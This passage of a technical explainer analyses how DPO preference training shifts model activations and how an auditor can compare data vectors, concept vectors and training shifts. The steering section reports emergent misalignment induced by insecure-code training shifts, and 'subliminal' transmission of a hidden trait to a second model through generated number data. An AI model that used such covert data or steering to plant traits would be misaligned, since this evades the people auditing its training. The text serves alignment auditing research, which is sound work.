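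Raina and colleagues also subtracted $v^\star$ from the DPO model's activations, which almost restored the original model's behaviour. This follows largely from the high cosines. If the activations after DPO are roughly the original ones plus $v^\star$, subtracting $v^\star$ roughly recovers the originals, and the unchanged output layer produces roughly the original predictions. The experiment confirms that the average shift has a large effect, but it adds little evidence about what the shift means. It also can't support their broader conclusion that DPO teaches models to behave without changing what they "believe".

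Most importantly for interpreting preference data, they didn't compare $v^\star$ with a chosen-minus-rejected vector. They read activations on prompts, where the chosen-minus-rejected difference is zero because both responses share the same prompt. High cosines between individual shifts and their average therefore don't show that the shift matches the preference data.

### Why the shift could differ from the data

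There is also a mathematical reason to expect a difference. Suppose DPO could change a model only by adding one vector $s$ to its activations at a given layer. At the start of training, when $s = 0$, the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\nabla_s \mathcal{L} = -\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_s\log\pi_s(y^+\mid x) - \nabla_s\log\pi_s(y^-\mid x)\right]$$

The factor of one half is the magnitude of the slope of $-\log\sigma(u)$ at zero. The first training step moves $s$ along the average difference between two gradients, which point toward changes that would make a response more likely. The chosen-minus-rejected vector is an average difference between activations, which represent a response already written. A direction that detects long answers, for example, does not necessarily make a model write them.

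In practice, the activation difference may still be a better predictor than the gradient. *Where do LLM values come from* tried activations, gradients and text embeddings, and activations gave the most consistent results. Gradients may be noisier, or may describe only the first steps of training well. Real DPO also changes weights throughout the model, so it can move activations differently at each layer and token.

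### What DPO changes inside the model

An early explanation of how DPO reduces toxicity was that it mainly lowers the activity of a few neurons that promote toxic words. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) tested this with activation patching, which copies selected activations from one model into another. Changing only the toxic neurons gave a partial reduction of 2.5% to 24%, depending on the model, much less than DPO achieved.

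The rest came from small changes to many neurons. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector $w_i$ to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation $a_i$. If $t$ is a direction that represents toxicity, changing the neurons' activations changes the total along $t$ by

$$\sum_i \Delta a_i\,(w_i\cdot t)$$

Turning down a neuron that points toward toxicity lowers this sum, and so does turning up one that points away from it. A thousand neurons that each contribute -0.01 have the same total effect as one that contributes -10. The researchers found four groups of neurons that contributed to the reduction, and patching all four matched or exceeded the effect of DPO.

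They also edited activations based on how each neuron's vector was oriented relative to toxicity, without using preference pairs or the DPO model's activations. This reduced toxicity more than DPO did. A change spread over many neurons can therefore follow a single concept direction, so Raina and colleagues could be right about a large common shift even if no small set of neurons causes it.

But the experiment began with a known toxicity direction and measured toxicity, so it can't show whether DPO also changed other concepts. The training shift in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* lay in a few directions, so one vector probably leaves out some of what preference training does.

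### Steering with a training shift

A training shift can serve as a steering vector. For *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, researchers fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 27B to write insecure code and computed the shift from 6,000 coding requests without answers. Adding this shift to the original model increased coherent harmful answers in all 16 categories of two safety benchmarks, including disinformation and financial advice. Shifts from training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports had similarly broad effects.

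These shifts come from SFT, but they show how much an audit of the text could miss. Someone reading the insecure code might expect a model trained on it to write more insecure code, but probably not disinformation. In the study of Olmo's values, text embeddings failed to predict how training on buggy code would change a model's values, while activation differences correlated moderately with the changes.

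Steering results of this kind need a comparison with random vectors, because earlier research cited in the same paper found that even random vectors can weaken refusals. As steering strength increased, the harmful answers became more common, then less common because the text became incoherent.

Two other studies support the idea that training shifts carry specific information. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports this for models trained on narrow tasks. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) tests a case where the vector behind the training data is known. A model steered with that vector generates data such as lists of numbers, and a second model trains on the data. The researchers then measure whether the second model's activations shift toward the original vector, both on prompts about numbers and on prompts related to the hidden trait. In a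 simplified version, they train only a new vector on the data, and its cosine similarity with the original rises steadily as the training loss falls.

A similar experiment would be useful for DPO. Researchers could generate chosen responses with a known steering vector and rejected ones without it, then check whether the chosen-minus-rejected vector and the training shift both recover it.

### What an auditor can infer

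Each of the three vectors gives an auditor different information. The chosen-minus-rejected vector $\bar d$ shows what the labels could reward, but not whether the model will learn it. A concept vector $v$ represents something a researcher can detect or steer, but training may not change how much the model expresses it. The training shift $s$ measures how training changed the model, but doesn't identify which concept changed or which data caused it.

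They are more useful together. Suppose all three come from response tokens at the same layer of models before and after DPO, and that $v$ represents refusal. The dot products $\bar d\cdot v$ and $s\cdot v$ then suggest different explanations:

| Data, $\bar d\cdot v$ | Training shift, $s\cdot v$ | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | The data probably taught the model to refuse less |
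| Negative | Near zero | The model rarely refused before training, or DPO changed refusals through another direction |
| Near zero | Negative | Opposite preferences cancelled in the data, or the model learned to refuse less from a related attribute |
| Near zero | Near zero | Refusals may be unchanged, or may have changed only on rare kinds of prompt |

A dot product should count as "near zero" only if it is no larger than the dot products with random directions and with vectors from shuffled labels. Splitting the data by type of prompt would help with the last two rows, since it can reveal preferences that cancel in the average. The auditor should also count refusals in the model's answers, because steering can change how often the model refuses even when two vectors have a low cosine similarity.

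Even when both dot products are negative, something else could have caused both. The best check is to remove or relabel the pairs responsible and train again, as Xiao and Aranguri did. No published study appears to have measured all three vectors on one model and then retrained it, although Dolci and the public Olmo checkpoints provide everything needed.
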